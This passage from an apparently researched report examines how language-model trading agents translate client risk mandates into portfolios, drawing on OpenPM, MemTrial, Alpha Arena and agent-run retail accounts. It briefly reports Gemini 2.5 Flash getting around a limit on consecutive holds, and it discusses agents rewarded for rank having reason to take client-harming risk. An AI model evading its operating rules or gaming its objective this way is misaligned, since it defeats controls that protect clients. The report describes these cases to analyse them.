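| Shrink all stocks to leave 25% in cash | 25% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |

The order of these steps affects the result. If the code had made room for the cash before applying the caps, stock A would have shrunk to 27.6%, which is below its cap, and stayed there. Both portfolios obey the mandate, but the second is closer to the weight the model gave A. Researchers often leave out such details. They reported how the agent's decisions became trades for only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely.

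An adherence report then records any breaches. The report is informative only if it covers the model's proposal as well as the final portfolio, because the final portfolio obeys the limits regardless of the proposal.

### Ninety proposals

The researchers compared five constructors: GPT-4o mini (2024), GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max (all 2025), and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026). Each received six sets of analysts' scores, and each set was used with pools of 30, 40 and 50 stocks, for a total of 90 proposals across the five constructors. All the proposals were for a single trading date in March 2026 and used the balanced mandate.

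Every proposal met both limits before the critic made any changes. None had more than 20 stocks, and the largest holding was exactly 10% in 24 proposals and smaller in the rest. The critic only had to enforce the hidden liquidity limits, which affected 37 proposals, including 33 of the 36 from GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max.

This supports the explanation that models complied poorly in PortBench because the prompt that set the weights didn't mention the client's limits. *OpenPM*'s constructors saw the limits, and even the oldest one followed them. But *OpenPM*'s limits are also easier to follow. A model can check a 10% cap one stock at a time, whereas keeping PortBench's 53 stocks and cryptocurrencies below a combined 40% requires adding up many small numbers. The comparison also covered only the balanced mandate, so it doesn't show whether the models would have followed stricter limits.

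Meeting the limits was also a poor guide to how the portfolio would perform. Given the same analysts' scores, GPT-5 chose 15 stocks and gained 11.5% in two months, while GPT-4o mini chose ten and gained 0.7%. Almost the whole difference came from Intel, which GPT-4o mini left out. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash because it held nearly all cash whatever the evidence, even though a portfolio entirely in cash satisfies every limit in the balanced mandate.

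### Two meanings of "conservative"

The balanced mandate did little to protect clients from a fall in the market. With pools of 50 stocks, the constructors' average maximum drawdowns ranged from 7.3% to 9.0%, compared with 8.6% for an S&P 500 index fund. The mandate caps how much the client can lose on one company but lets the agent put everything into shares.

The next table compares the presets with PortBench's profiles, using a 23% fall in stocks like that of October 1987. It assumes that the agent puts as much as it can into stocks and that other assets keep their value.

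| Profile | Maximum in stocks, *OpenPM* | Loss in the fall | Maximum in stocks and crypto, PortBench | Loss in the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 90% | 20.7% | 40% | 9.2% |
| Balanced | 100% | 23% | 65% | 15% |
| Aggressive | 100% | 23% | 90% | 20.7% |

A conservative client under the first translation can lose as much as an aggressive client under the second. That loss would be twice the 10% drawdown that PortBench allows for a conservative client, even though the agent obeyed every limit it was given.

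*OpenPM*'s presets differ mainly in how widely they diversify. If each stock has a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.5 with every other stock, a conservative portfolio of 30 equal holdings and 10% cash has a volatility of 25.9%, and an aggressive portfolio of four equal holdings has a volatility of 31.6%. Charles Schwab's model portfolios cover a much wider range of volatility, from 9.1% to 20.5%.

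The looser definition has a reasonable defence. The account can hold only shares and cash, and a client with plenty of bonds elsewhere might want a "conservative" stock portfolio to be well diversified but almost fully invested. The agent can't tell from the word "conservative" alone whether it applies to this account or to everything the client owns.

Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. *MemTrial*, a portfolio agent from October 2026, takes its 40% cap on risky assets for conservative investors from PortBench, but it counts real estate as risky and PortBench does not. An equally weighted portfolio of the benchmark's 98 assets has 54% in risky assets by PortBench's definition and 64% by *MemTrial*'s.

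Enforcing limits can't correct a poor translation of the client's risk tolerance into those limits, so a designer should test the translation separately. One way is to find the riskiest portfolio the limits allow, calculate what it would lose in a severe market, and ask the client whether that loss is acceptable. This reveals problems that testing a typical portfolio would miss.

### Limits combined with a utility function

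Limits don't determine how much risk to take within them. *MemTrial* therefore gives each investor a cap on risky assets, a floor on defensive ones (bonds and cash), and a gamma. The last column of the table below adds the share in stocks that gamma alone would imply in the earlier stock example.

| Investor | Maximum in risky assets | Minimum in defensive assets | Gamma | Share in stocks implied by gamma |
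|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40% | 40% | 10 | 15% |
| Balanced | 65% | 20% | 5 | 31% |
| Aggressive | 90% | 5% | 2 | 77% |

The score for each decision is the return after trading costs minus gamma/2 times the variance. Suppose a portfolio gains 2% over 20 trading days with a daily volatility of 1%. The variance over the period is 20 × 0.01² = 0.002, so the score is 1% for the conservative investor and 1.8% for the aggressive one.

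Code corrects each portfolio before scoring it. When the list of assets is long, the code picks the allowed portfolio with the smallest sum of squared changes in weights. Suppose the model proposes 40% and 20% in two stock funds, 15% and 5% in two bond funds, and 20% in gold. For the conservative investor, the code moves 10 percentage points out of each stock fund and 10 into each bond fund. This leaves 30% and 10% in stocks, 25% and 15% in bonds, and 20% in gold. The larger stock fund loses a quarter of its weight and the smaller one loses half, so the stock holdings become more concentrated. Shrinking both stock funds by a third would have met the same stock cap and kept their proportions.

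*MemTrial* was built to study how agents learn from memory. Many agents judge a past experience, such as a written lesson, by the result of the decision that used it, but that result mostly reflects what the market did. On each date, *MemTrial* retrieves four experiences and has the model write eight drafts, each using a different combination of them. For each experience, it then compares the average score of the drafts that used it with that of the drafts that didn't. Since all eight drafts are scored against the same market, much of the market's effect cancels out.

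The agent acts on these estimates only after they have predicted results on new dates. Until then, it holds a blend that starts with 90% in an equally weighted portfolio, adjusted to meet the investor's limits, and 10% in the average draft. The proportions change as results arrive.

GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) wrote the drafts in the main tests, and the number of runs shows that all three investors shared the same drafts. So the model never had to interpret the words "conservative" or "aggressive", and the three portfolios differed only because of the code's limits and scores.

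The researchers give detailed results for the balanced investor. Each cell shows the total return, followed by the largest drawdown.

| Test | Equal weighting | *MemTrial* | GPT-4.1 mini without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench's assets, 2023–24 | 61.2%, 5.6% | 59.6%, 5.5% | 48.5%, 7.3% |
| Four stocks, October 2020 to May 2021 | 19.1%, 5.7% | 19.0%, 5.7% | 14.6%, 6.3% |
| Five asset classes, May 2020 to March 2026 | 82.0%, 12.0% | 79.9%, 13.1% | 88.3%, 13.9% |

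The agent's wealth also stayed close to that of equal weighting for the conservative and aggressive investors, while the other language-model agents diverged from it and mostly fell behind. An exception was the five asset classes, where the model without memory finished ahead of equal weighting for the balanced and aggressive investors. It built that lead before its training data ended in June 2024, and afterwards it trailed equal weighting for all three investors. The model's recall of past markets could explain this, although hiding the dates from it did not remove its earlier advantage.

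The agent's steadiness came mostly from its starting blend. On the first two data sets, the agent acted on its estimates in at most 0.6% of decisions, and other agents given the same blend came within 1% of its score. These tests are therefore better evidence that a sensible default portfolio helps than that learning from memory does.

The backtests also show that portfolios held to the same limits can differ in risk. On PortBench's assets, averaged over the three investors, the model without memory earned 2.12% a month before costs and equal weighting earned 2.25%. The model's penalty for risk was 0.34 percentage points a month, compared with 0.21 for equal weighting, even though code had corrected both portfolios to meet the same mandates.

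Gamma had less influence than its place in the score suggests. It affected which drafts the agent favoured and how far the agent moved away from equal weighting, but no part of the system searched for the portfolio that gamma implies. In the stock example, a conservative investor at the 40% cap on stocks has a certainty equivalent of 2% − 2.6% = −0.6% a year relative to cash, so by that investor's own utility function, the portfolio is worse than holding no stocks.

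### Trading only part of the money

An even simpler rule limits how much money the agent commits to a trade. *TRUSTTRADE* (Li, Gonsalves and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that had to trade the full amount with agents that could trade part of it. The agents traded Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. For GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 (2025), the paper reports that partial allocation reduced the average return from 29.6% to 12.5% and the largest drawdown from 12.1% to 5.0%.

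Both figures fell by almost 60%, roughly what would happen if a client kept about 40% of the money in the original strategy and the rest in cash. Partial allocation therefore seems to have reduced risk without making the agents better at avoiding losses. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the paper also reports that GPT-4o mini earned much less than the larger models under full allocation, which is hard to reconcile with a starting average of 29.6%.

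The rule didn't fix the level of risk either. When Li and colleagues filtered the agents' information to keep only evidence that several models agreed on, the average return under partial allocation rose from roughly 10% to 26%, and the largest drawdown rose from about 3% to 8%. A client's largest drawdown could have more than doubled because the agent read the news differently, even though the mandate stayed the same.

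They also tested a language model as a risk manager. With GPT-4o mini, this extra agent didn't consistently improve returns or risk, and its decisions largely repeated the trading agent's. A second model can miss the same problems as the first, whereas a coded cap doesn't depend on either model's judgment. These results cover only three large technology companies over three months, and the models may have learned about that period in training.

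### What enforcement costs

Code enforces a limit regardless of why the model chose a holding. Suppose a model buys equal amounts of an oil producer and an airline because a rise in oil prices tends to help the first and hurt the second. If a liquidity limit cuts only the airline, the client is left with a bet on oil that the model did not propose. The model could fix this if the software returned the corrected portfolio and prompted it for a new proposal, but that would require another model call.

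Limits can also force trades. Suppose a stock makes up 10% of a portfolio, its price holds steady, and everything else falls 20%. The stock now makes up 12.2%, so code that reapplies a 10% cap sells some of the one holding that did not fall. Selling incurs fees and sometimes taxes. In a separate *OpenPM* test with daily trading, the most active agents traded more than 40 times the portfolio's average value in 44 days, which cost them roughly two percentage points of return. Those agents chose their own trades, but frequent trades forced by a cap could also be expensive. A designer can reduce the cost by having the code sell only when a holding exceeds its cap by a set margin.

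Checking limits only at the time of purchase avoids forced trades but weakens the protection. In the Intel example, GPT-5's portfolio started with 8.5%, or about $85,000, in the stock and made $104,000 on it. Since the agent bought once and held, Intel must have grown to about 17% of the portfolio, above the 10% cap. Enforcing the cap every day would have required selling Intel as it rose, which would have given up part of the profit but protected the client if the price had fallen back.

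Some models also treat a limit as a target. GPT-4o mini usually chose about ten stocks and held each near the 10% cap, which is the least diversified portfolio that the balanced mandate allows without holding cash. Conventional software can do the same. PortBench used an optimiser to build reference portfolios that satisfy each profile's limits. Under the balanced profile, these portfolios put between 24% and 72% of the money into a single asset, because the limits covered groups of assets but not individual ones. A cap on individual assets would prevent that, but the optimiser would probably then concentrate the money in some other way that the caps didn't cover. A volatility target, or a utility function that the code maximises, would give the agent a reason to stop short of the limits.

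## Live trading and accounts run by agents

The best-known live test of language models is Alpha Arena, a public contest that the company Nof1 runs with real money. In the first season, the models had no risk mandate. The next season had a partly new line-up, and each model traded under several sets of instructions.

### A contest without a risk mandate

In October 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts let a trader bet on a price rising or falling without owning the asset. The trader puts up part of the position's value as a stake, and leverage is the position's value divided by that stake. At 20 times leverage, a 5% price move against the trader uses up the whole stake. The exchange closes the position shortly before that happens, which is called liquidation.

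Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the identical instructions given to every model. Every two or three minutes, a model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, and replied with any trade to make, including the quantity, leverage and exit plan. Its only goal was to maximise profit. Nof1 also showed each model its own Sharpe ratio to discourage risky behaviour, but that ratio doesn't determine how much risk to take. Nof1 left the size of each position to the model's "internal risk preference".

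Other parts of the instructions probably raised the risk. In early trials, the models traded so often that fees consumed their gains. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage, encouraging fewer but larger positions, and tying their size to the model's reported confidence. Qwen3 Max usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, whatever their results. Qwen3 Max also took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's. The level of confidence a model tended to report may therefore have partly determined how much risk it took.

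In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought $67,000 of bitcoin at 20 times leverage when it had $10,259 in its account and already held a $12,400 position in another cryptocurrency. The two positions together were worth 7.7 times the account. A 1.5% fall in bitcoin would have triggered the model's stop-loss order and lost about a tenth of the account. In its reasoning before the trade, the model called for "strict adherence to predefined risk thresholds". Bitcoin rose to the model's target within 16 hours, for a gain of about $1,800 before fees.

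If bitcoin's volatility is 50% a year, holding 6.5 times a client's wealth in bitcoin is justified under the Merton formula only when bitcoin is expected to beat cash by more than 160% a year while the trade lasts. That figure is for a client with a gamma of 1. For a client with a gamma of 5, it is more than 800%.

The season ended on 3 November with the following balances, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

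| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

A later Chinese account, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), lists the same two winners but gives different losses for the other four, such as 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

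The final balances don't show how much risk the winners took. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max had both more than doubled their money by about 27 October. By the end, DeepSeek had therefore lost at least 48% from its peak and Qwen at least 39%. Both drawdowns exceed the 35% that PortBench, the ten-model backtest, allows an aggressive client. Much of DeepSeek's loss came in the last three days. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* gives its balance on 31 October as $14,764, with leverage of 12.9, so it lost 29% after that date.

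Ross also simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage, and about 10% of the runs matched the best model's mid-contest profit. However, the contest had six entrants, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

### Eight models under four mandates

Season 1.5 began on 20 November 2025 and officially lasted two weeks. Eight models traded contracts that track a technology-heavy index and the shares of large US technology companies. Each model ran four $10,000 accounts, one in each of four modes. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) and Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* describe the modes.

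- The baseline mode provided market news and a memory of earlier decisions.
- Monk mode stressed "capital preservation, survival, and stronger risk management practices", set thresholds for risk and encouraged less trading.
- Situational awareness mode showed each model its rank among the entrants and made finishing first the goal.
- Maximum leverage mode required leverage of 20 on the index and 10 on individual shares.

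The accounts together lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 made a profit, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported.

Lu's paper, a student project, compares the baseline and monk modes for seven of the models. Its totals appear to run until about 12 December, after the official end, because the accounts kept trading. The average leverage figures come from the paper and cover each account's trades.

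| Model | Profit or loss, baseline | Profit or loss, monk | Average leverage, baseline | Average leverage, monk | Fees, baseline | Fees, monk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | 9.4 | 9.4 | $1,305 | $1,923 |
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | 9.1 | 5.7 | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | 8.1 | 8.6 | $907 | $529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | 8.9 | 8.8 | $2,086 | $364 |
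| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | 8.4 | 8.8 | $1,876 | $1,067 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | 9.2 | 8.5 | $2,114 | $1,830 |
| Qwen3 Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | 8.6 | 7.1 | $1,299 | $582 |

All seven models did better in monk mode, losing 7% on average instead of 41%. Lower fees explain only about a sixth of the difference. Yet average leverage hardly changed, falling from 8.8 to 8.1.

These results are compatible because leverage is the ratio of a position to the money staked on it, not to the whole account. An agent that stakes $1,000 of a $10,000 account at 9 times leverage has a position worth 90% of the account. If it stakes $8,000 at the same leverage, the position is worth 720%. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agents studied had a median leverage setting of 5, but their positions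 were typically worth only about a tenth of the account. The models in monk mode may therefore have staked less money or stayed out of the market more often.

Account values measure risk better, and Lu recorded them weekly for two models. The drawdowns below use those values and the final totals. The actual drawdowns may have been larger, because weekly figures miss any falls that reversed within the week.

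| Model and mode | Average weekly change, up or down | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, baseline | 13.2% | at least 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, monk | 4.7% | at least 10% |
| Grok 4.20, baseline | 9.6% | at least 10% |
| Grok 4.20, monk | 3.2% | at least 3.5% |

For both models, weekly changes were about two-thirds smaller in monk mode. This is some of the best live evidence that a mandate can change how much risk a language model takes, and it doesn't depend on whether the trades made money. But there were only four weekly changes per account, and monk mode combined written instructions with thresholds. If monk mode's stop-losses were mandatory, as Sina describes them, code may have produced part of the effect.

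The models didn't follow every part of the mandate equally well. DeepSeek V3.1 paid 47% more in fees in monk mode, although the instructions encouraged it to trade less, while Grok 4.20 paid 69% less. Lu writes that Grok 4.20 traded less often in monk mode, but Lu's trade counts show it making about five times as many trades. Fees are probably the better guide to how much an agent traded, because an exchange can split one order into many small trades.

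Monk mode was also cautious only compared with the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 19% of its account in about three weeks when instructed to preserve capital. The same model lost 54% without the instruction, but a client who had asked for a conservative portfolio would still reasonably object to losing 19%.

In maximum leverage mode, the rule fixed the leverage, but each model chose how much to stake and which direction to bet. Within the first day, Gemini 3 Pro's account had grown to $11,743, while DeepSeek V3.1 had lost more than $1,000. A mandate that sets only the leverage therefore leaves most of the client's result to the model.

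### What showing a model its rank does

Finishing first is a different objective from making money. For an agent that is only trying to finish first, losing 5% and losing 50% are equally bad if neither wins. Suppose an agent with one trade left is 10% behind a leader who has moved everything into cash. It can take a sure gain of 1%, or a gamble with a 30% chance of gaining 12% and a 70% chance of losing 15%. Only the gamble gives it a chance of winning, even though the gamble loses 6.9% on average.

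An agent rewarded only for finishing first has a reason to seek risk even when nobody is ahead. If eight agents have independent, normally distributed returns with the same average and a volatility of 10%, each has a 12.5% chance of finishing first. If one of them raises its volatility to 20%, its chance rises to 26%, and at 40% it is 37%. Its chance of finishing last rises by the same amount, but the objective includes no penalty for that.

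A leader has the opposite incentive. It can protect its position by copying its closest rival, because the gap between them then stays about the same whatever the market does. If that rival holds a single volatile stock, the leader protects its rank by holding that stock too, which can expose the client to a large loss.

It is unclear whether the models in Alpha Arena behaved this way. Grok 4.20 achieved the best result of the season in the mode where it could see its rank. One Aigazine article reported its balance as $13,459, a gain of 35%, while another gave its top balance as $16,171, perhaps on a later date. Grok 4.20 made only 158 trades, compared with 1,418 by Qwen3 Max under the same prompt. Sina notes that the contest can't show whether Grok 4.20 traded so little because of its rank or because of market conditions. Lu left this mode out of the comparison, so there are no matching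 figures for leverage or weekly changes.

A broker that shows an agent how its returns compare with those of other clients' agents could create the same incentive by accident. A safer design would show this comparison only to the client and give the agent only the information it needs to follow its mandate.

Nof1 planned to let models search the web and think longer in season 2, but the season had not started by late November 2026, according to Sina. All the Alpha Arena results above are therefore for models from 2025.

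### When the model matters and when it doesn't

Alpha Arena's models took very different amounts of risk under identical instructions. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion in the Agent Market Arena, which uses live prices but simulated money. The study combined five language models with four agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's information, memory and decisions. One framework was a single agent with a memory, and another imitated a hedge fund with a team of agents based on famous investors. Over two months, the agents traded Tesla and BioMarin shares, bitcoin and ether.

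Changing the framework affected results more than changing the model. The framework that imitated a trading firm and the one that imitated a hedge fund took more risk. Each framework comes with its own prompts and roles, so a client who chooses one also chooses a risk mandate that is partly hidden.

The two contests gave models different amounts of freedom. In Alpha Arena, a model chose the size and leverage of its positions. In the Agent Market Arena, it could only choose "buy", "sell" or "hold" once a day for each asset, and a buy or sell signal always counted as a full-sized position. Because models could not vary the size of their positions there, the weaker effect of the choice of model in that contest is not evidence that models share the same risk tolerance.

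The choice of model still mattered within a framework. The table compares the results of the single-agent framework with three of the models against holding each stock.

| Strategy | Tesla: return | Tesla: volatility | Tesla: largest drawdown | BioMarin: return | BioMarin: volatility | BioMarin: largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 46.9% | 40.9% | 6.3% | −6.9% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
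| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 42.3% | 6.3% | −5.3% | 27.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 34.4% | 4.4% | 3.8% | 24.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.6% | 42.3% | 8.5% | −13.9% | 25.2% | 19.6% |

The three agents had similar volatility when trading BioMarin, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had more than twice the drawdown of GPT-4.1, probably because it bet in the wrong direction more often. That would reflect worse forecasting, not a higher tolerance for risk.

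The scoring may also understate some agents' risk. Qian and colleagues describe "hold" as keeping the current position, but their formula gives a return of zero for any day with a "hold" signal. Under that formula, an agent that buys a stock and holds it through a crash records no loss.

### Accounts with a risk slider

Some products let ordinary users set an agent's risk level. Barton and colleagues studied two that their research group had built. In the first, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, users funded 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency, and Qwen3-235B traded 12 highly speculative tokens for them. In the second, several hundred agents traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026. Most used simulated money and the model Qwen3.7-Plus.

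Both products had sliders with levels from 1 to 5 for risk tolerance, trading frequency, trade size, holding style and diversification. Users could also describe a strategy in words.

In the second product, each step up the risk slider added 0.425 to an agent's leverage on average. If the middle setting corresponds to the overall median of 5, leverage rises from about 4.2 at the most cautious setting to about 5.9 at the boldest, an increase of only about 40%. When users named a number in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely.

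The agents also translated risk tolerance into leverage poorly, because they ignored how volatile each market was. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the market's recent volatility, and median leverage was 5 in every group. Prices typically moved 0.31% in an hour in the calmest group and 1.75% in the most volatile. At that leverage, these moves change the value of the stake by 1.5% and 8.8%. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile.

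To keep risk the same across these groups, an agent using 5x leverage in the calmest markets would have needed less than 1x in the most volatile. The choice of market therefore affected the client's risk far more than the risk slider did. A slider that set a volatility target would have avoided this if the volatility forecast was reasonably accurate.

Another slider, trading frequency, mattered more for severe losses. Trend-following agents with this slider at 5 held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had none. Users who chose these settings may have differed in other ways, so the slider may not be the whole cause. Still, a client would hardly expect a trading frequency setting to be so strongly linked to the chance of losing a stake.

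Barton and colleagues tried a prompt that required agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, but it didn't change the position sizes they chose. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. Those positions ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the rest. The calculation probably didn't cause the higher liquidation rate, since agents were more likely to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

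The products also handled conflicts between settings differently. In the first, sliders limited what the written strategy could do. When users set the activity slider to its lowest level but insisted on trading in their written instructions, their agents traded in 4% of turns, up from 1.5%. In the second, written instructions often overrode the frequency slider. A client who combines a cautious slider setting with a bold description should be told which one takes priority.

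Users of the first product who relied only on the sliders did best. Of those 87 users, 41% made a profit, compared with 16% of all accounts. Users chose how to use the product, so this doesn't prove that sliders lead to better decisions than words.

Many agents in the first product also acted together on 1 March, when 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Each account had its own risk settings, but they all used the same model and saw much of the same information.

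### What account controls express

By September 2026, Robinhood's customers could give agents instructions in plain English. Unless an account has other controls, the amount of risk depends on how the agent interprets those instructions. The table covers four common kinds of control for a client with $100,000 who gives an agent $5,000 and does not let it borrow.

| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
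|---|---|---|
| Budget of $5,000 | The total loss, to 5% of the client's wealth | Whether the agent buys Treasury bills or one volatile stock |
| List of permitted assets | The riskiest asset the agent can buy | How much of it the agent buys |
| Approval of each trade | Trades that the client notices are unsuitable | The combined risk of the trades the client approves |
| Loss limit of 10% | The loss, to about $500 unless prices jump | How much risk to take before reaching the limit |

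The loss limit is the closest to a statement of risk tolerance, while the other three mainly limit the damage. None of the four specifies how much extra return would justify more risk.

An agent that puts its whole $5,000 budget into a diversified stock fund can still suit a client with a gamma of 5, as long as the client's total stock holdings do not exceed the roughly $31,000 that the Merton formula gives in the earlier stock example.

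### Errors and bad risks

Some losses have nothing to do with risk tolerance. In one incident, an agent transferred about $250,000 instead of a small tip. This was an execution error, because no client would have wanted that payment, whatever their risk tolerance. By contrast, a bitcoin position worth several times the account is wrong for a cautious client but might be what an aggressive one asked for.

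Nof1 found several execution errors while preparing its first season. Some models misjudged the market because they read a list of prices in the wrong order, even though the prompt stated the order. Others behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. A small Qwen3 model planned to sell after a gain of 0.5% but recorded a selling price only 0.3% above its purchase price. It later detected the mismatch and kept the position.

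These errors can look like risk-taking in a trading record. An agent that reads prices backwards may buy into a falling market and appear bold. Making its mandate more cautious would reduce the loss but not correct the mistake. A cap on the size of a single payment or order helps whether the cause is an error or risk-taking.

Rules can also fail without any error. In one of Nof1's trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash was not allowed to choose "hold" more than three times in a row. It issued a neutral update to its trading plan, which counted as a different action, and then went back to holding. This evasion was harmless because it led to less trading, but an agent could get around a rule that limits risk in the same way.

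Bank supervisors treat both kinds of mistake as part of model risk, the risk of loss from a faulty or misused model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites revised guidance on model risk from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, dated April 2026, and a guideline that Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions announced in September 2025. Both cover how financial institutions manage their models. How much risk an agent should take for a particular client falls instead under the suitability rules for advisers and brokers.

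### What a short contest can measure

Live contests are poor tests of investing skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports 91 backtests with six models. Returns from two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed, were 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If returns are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run, so distinguishing two models whose true average returns differ by 2 points would take about 40 runs of each. A live contest usually runs each model once and can't repeat the same days.

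An agent can win a trading contest because it took more market risk while prices rose. In Wang's tests, movements in the market and in broad types of stock accounted for 78% of the typical run's return, and no model showed a statistically significant advantage beyond that. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests. ThinkAdvisor reports that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two.

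The amount of risk is easier to measure. If volatility is constant, 17 daily returns are enough to estimate it with a typical error of about 17% of its value. That is precise enough to detect the differences in Alpha Arena, where some models took positions several times as large as others, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring risk profiles.

Testing a mandate also requires the same model to trade under different instructions at the same time, as in season 1.5. All seven models in Lu's comparison lost less or earned more in monk mode than in the baseline. If the seven results were independent and the mode made no difference, the chance of this would be less than 1%. But the models traded the same few shares in the same weeks, so their results are closer to one observation than to seven. In a rising market, the baseline accounts might have earned more, even if the models had followed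 both mandates in the same way.

A better contest would run several accounts for each combination of model and mandate and publish the daily value of each account's positions relative to the account's size. Researchers could also save the information an agent received at each decision and replay it under another mandate. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from live trading with several leading models. They found no clear difference in the quality of the decisions, but some models were much more likely than others to make the same choice again.
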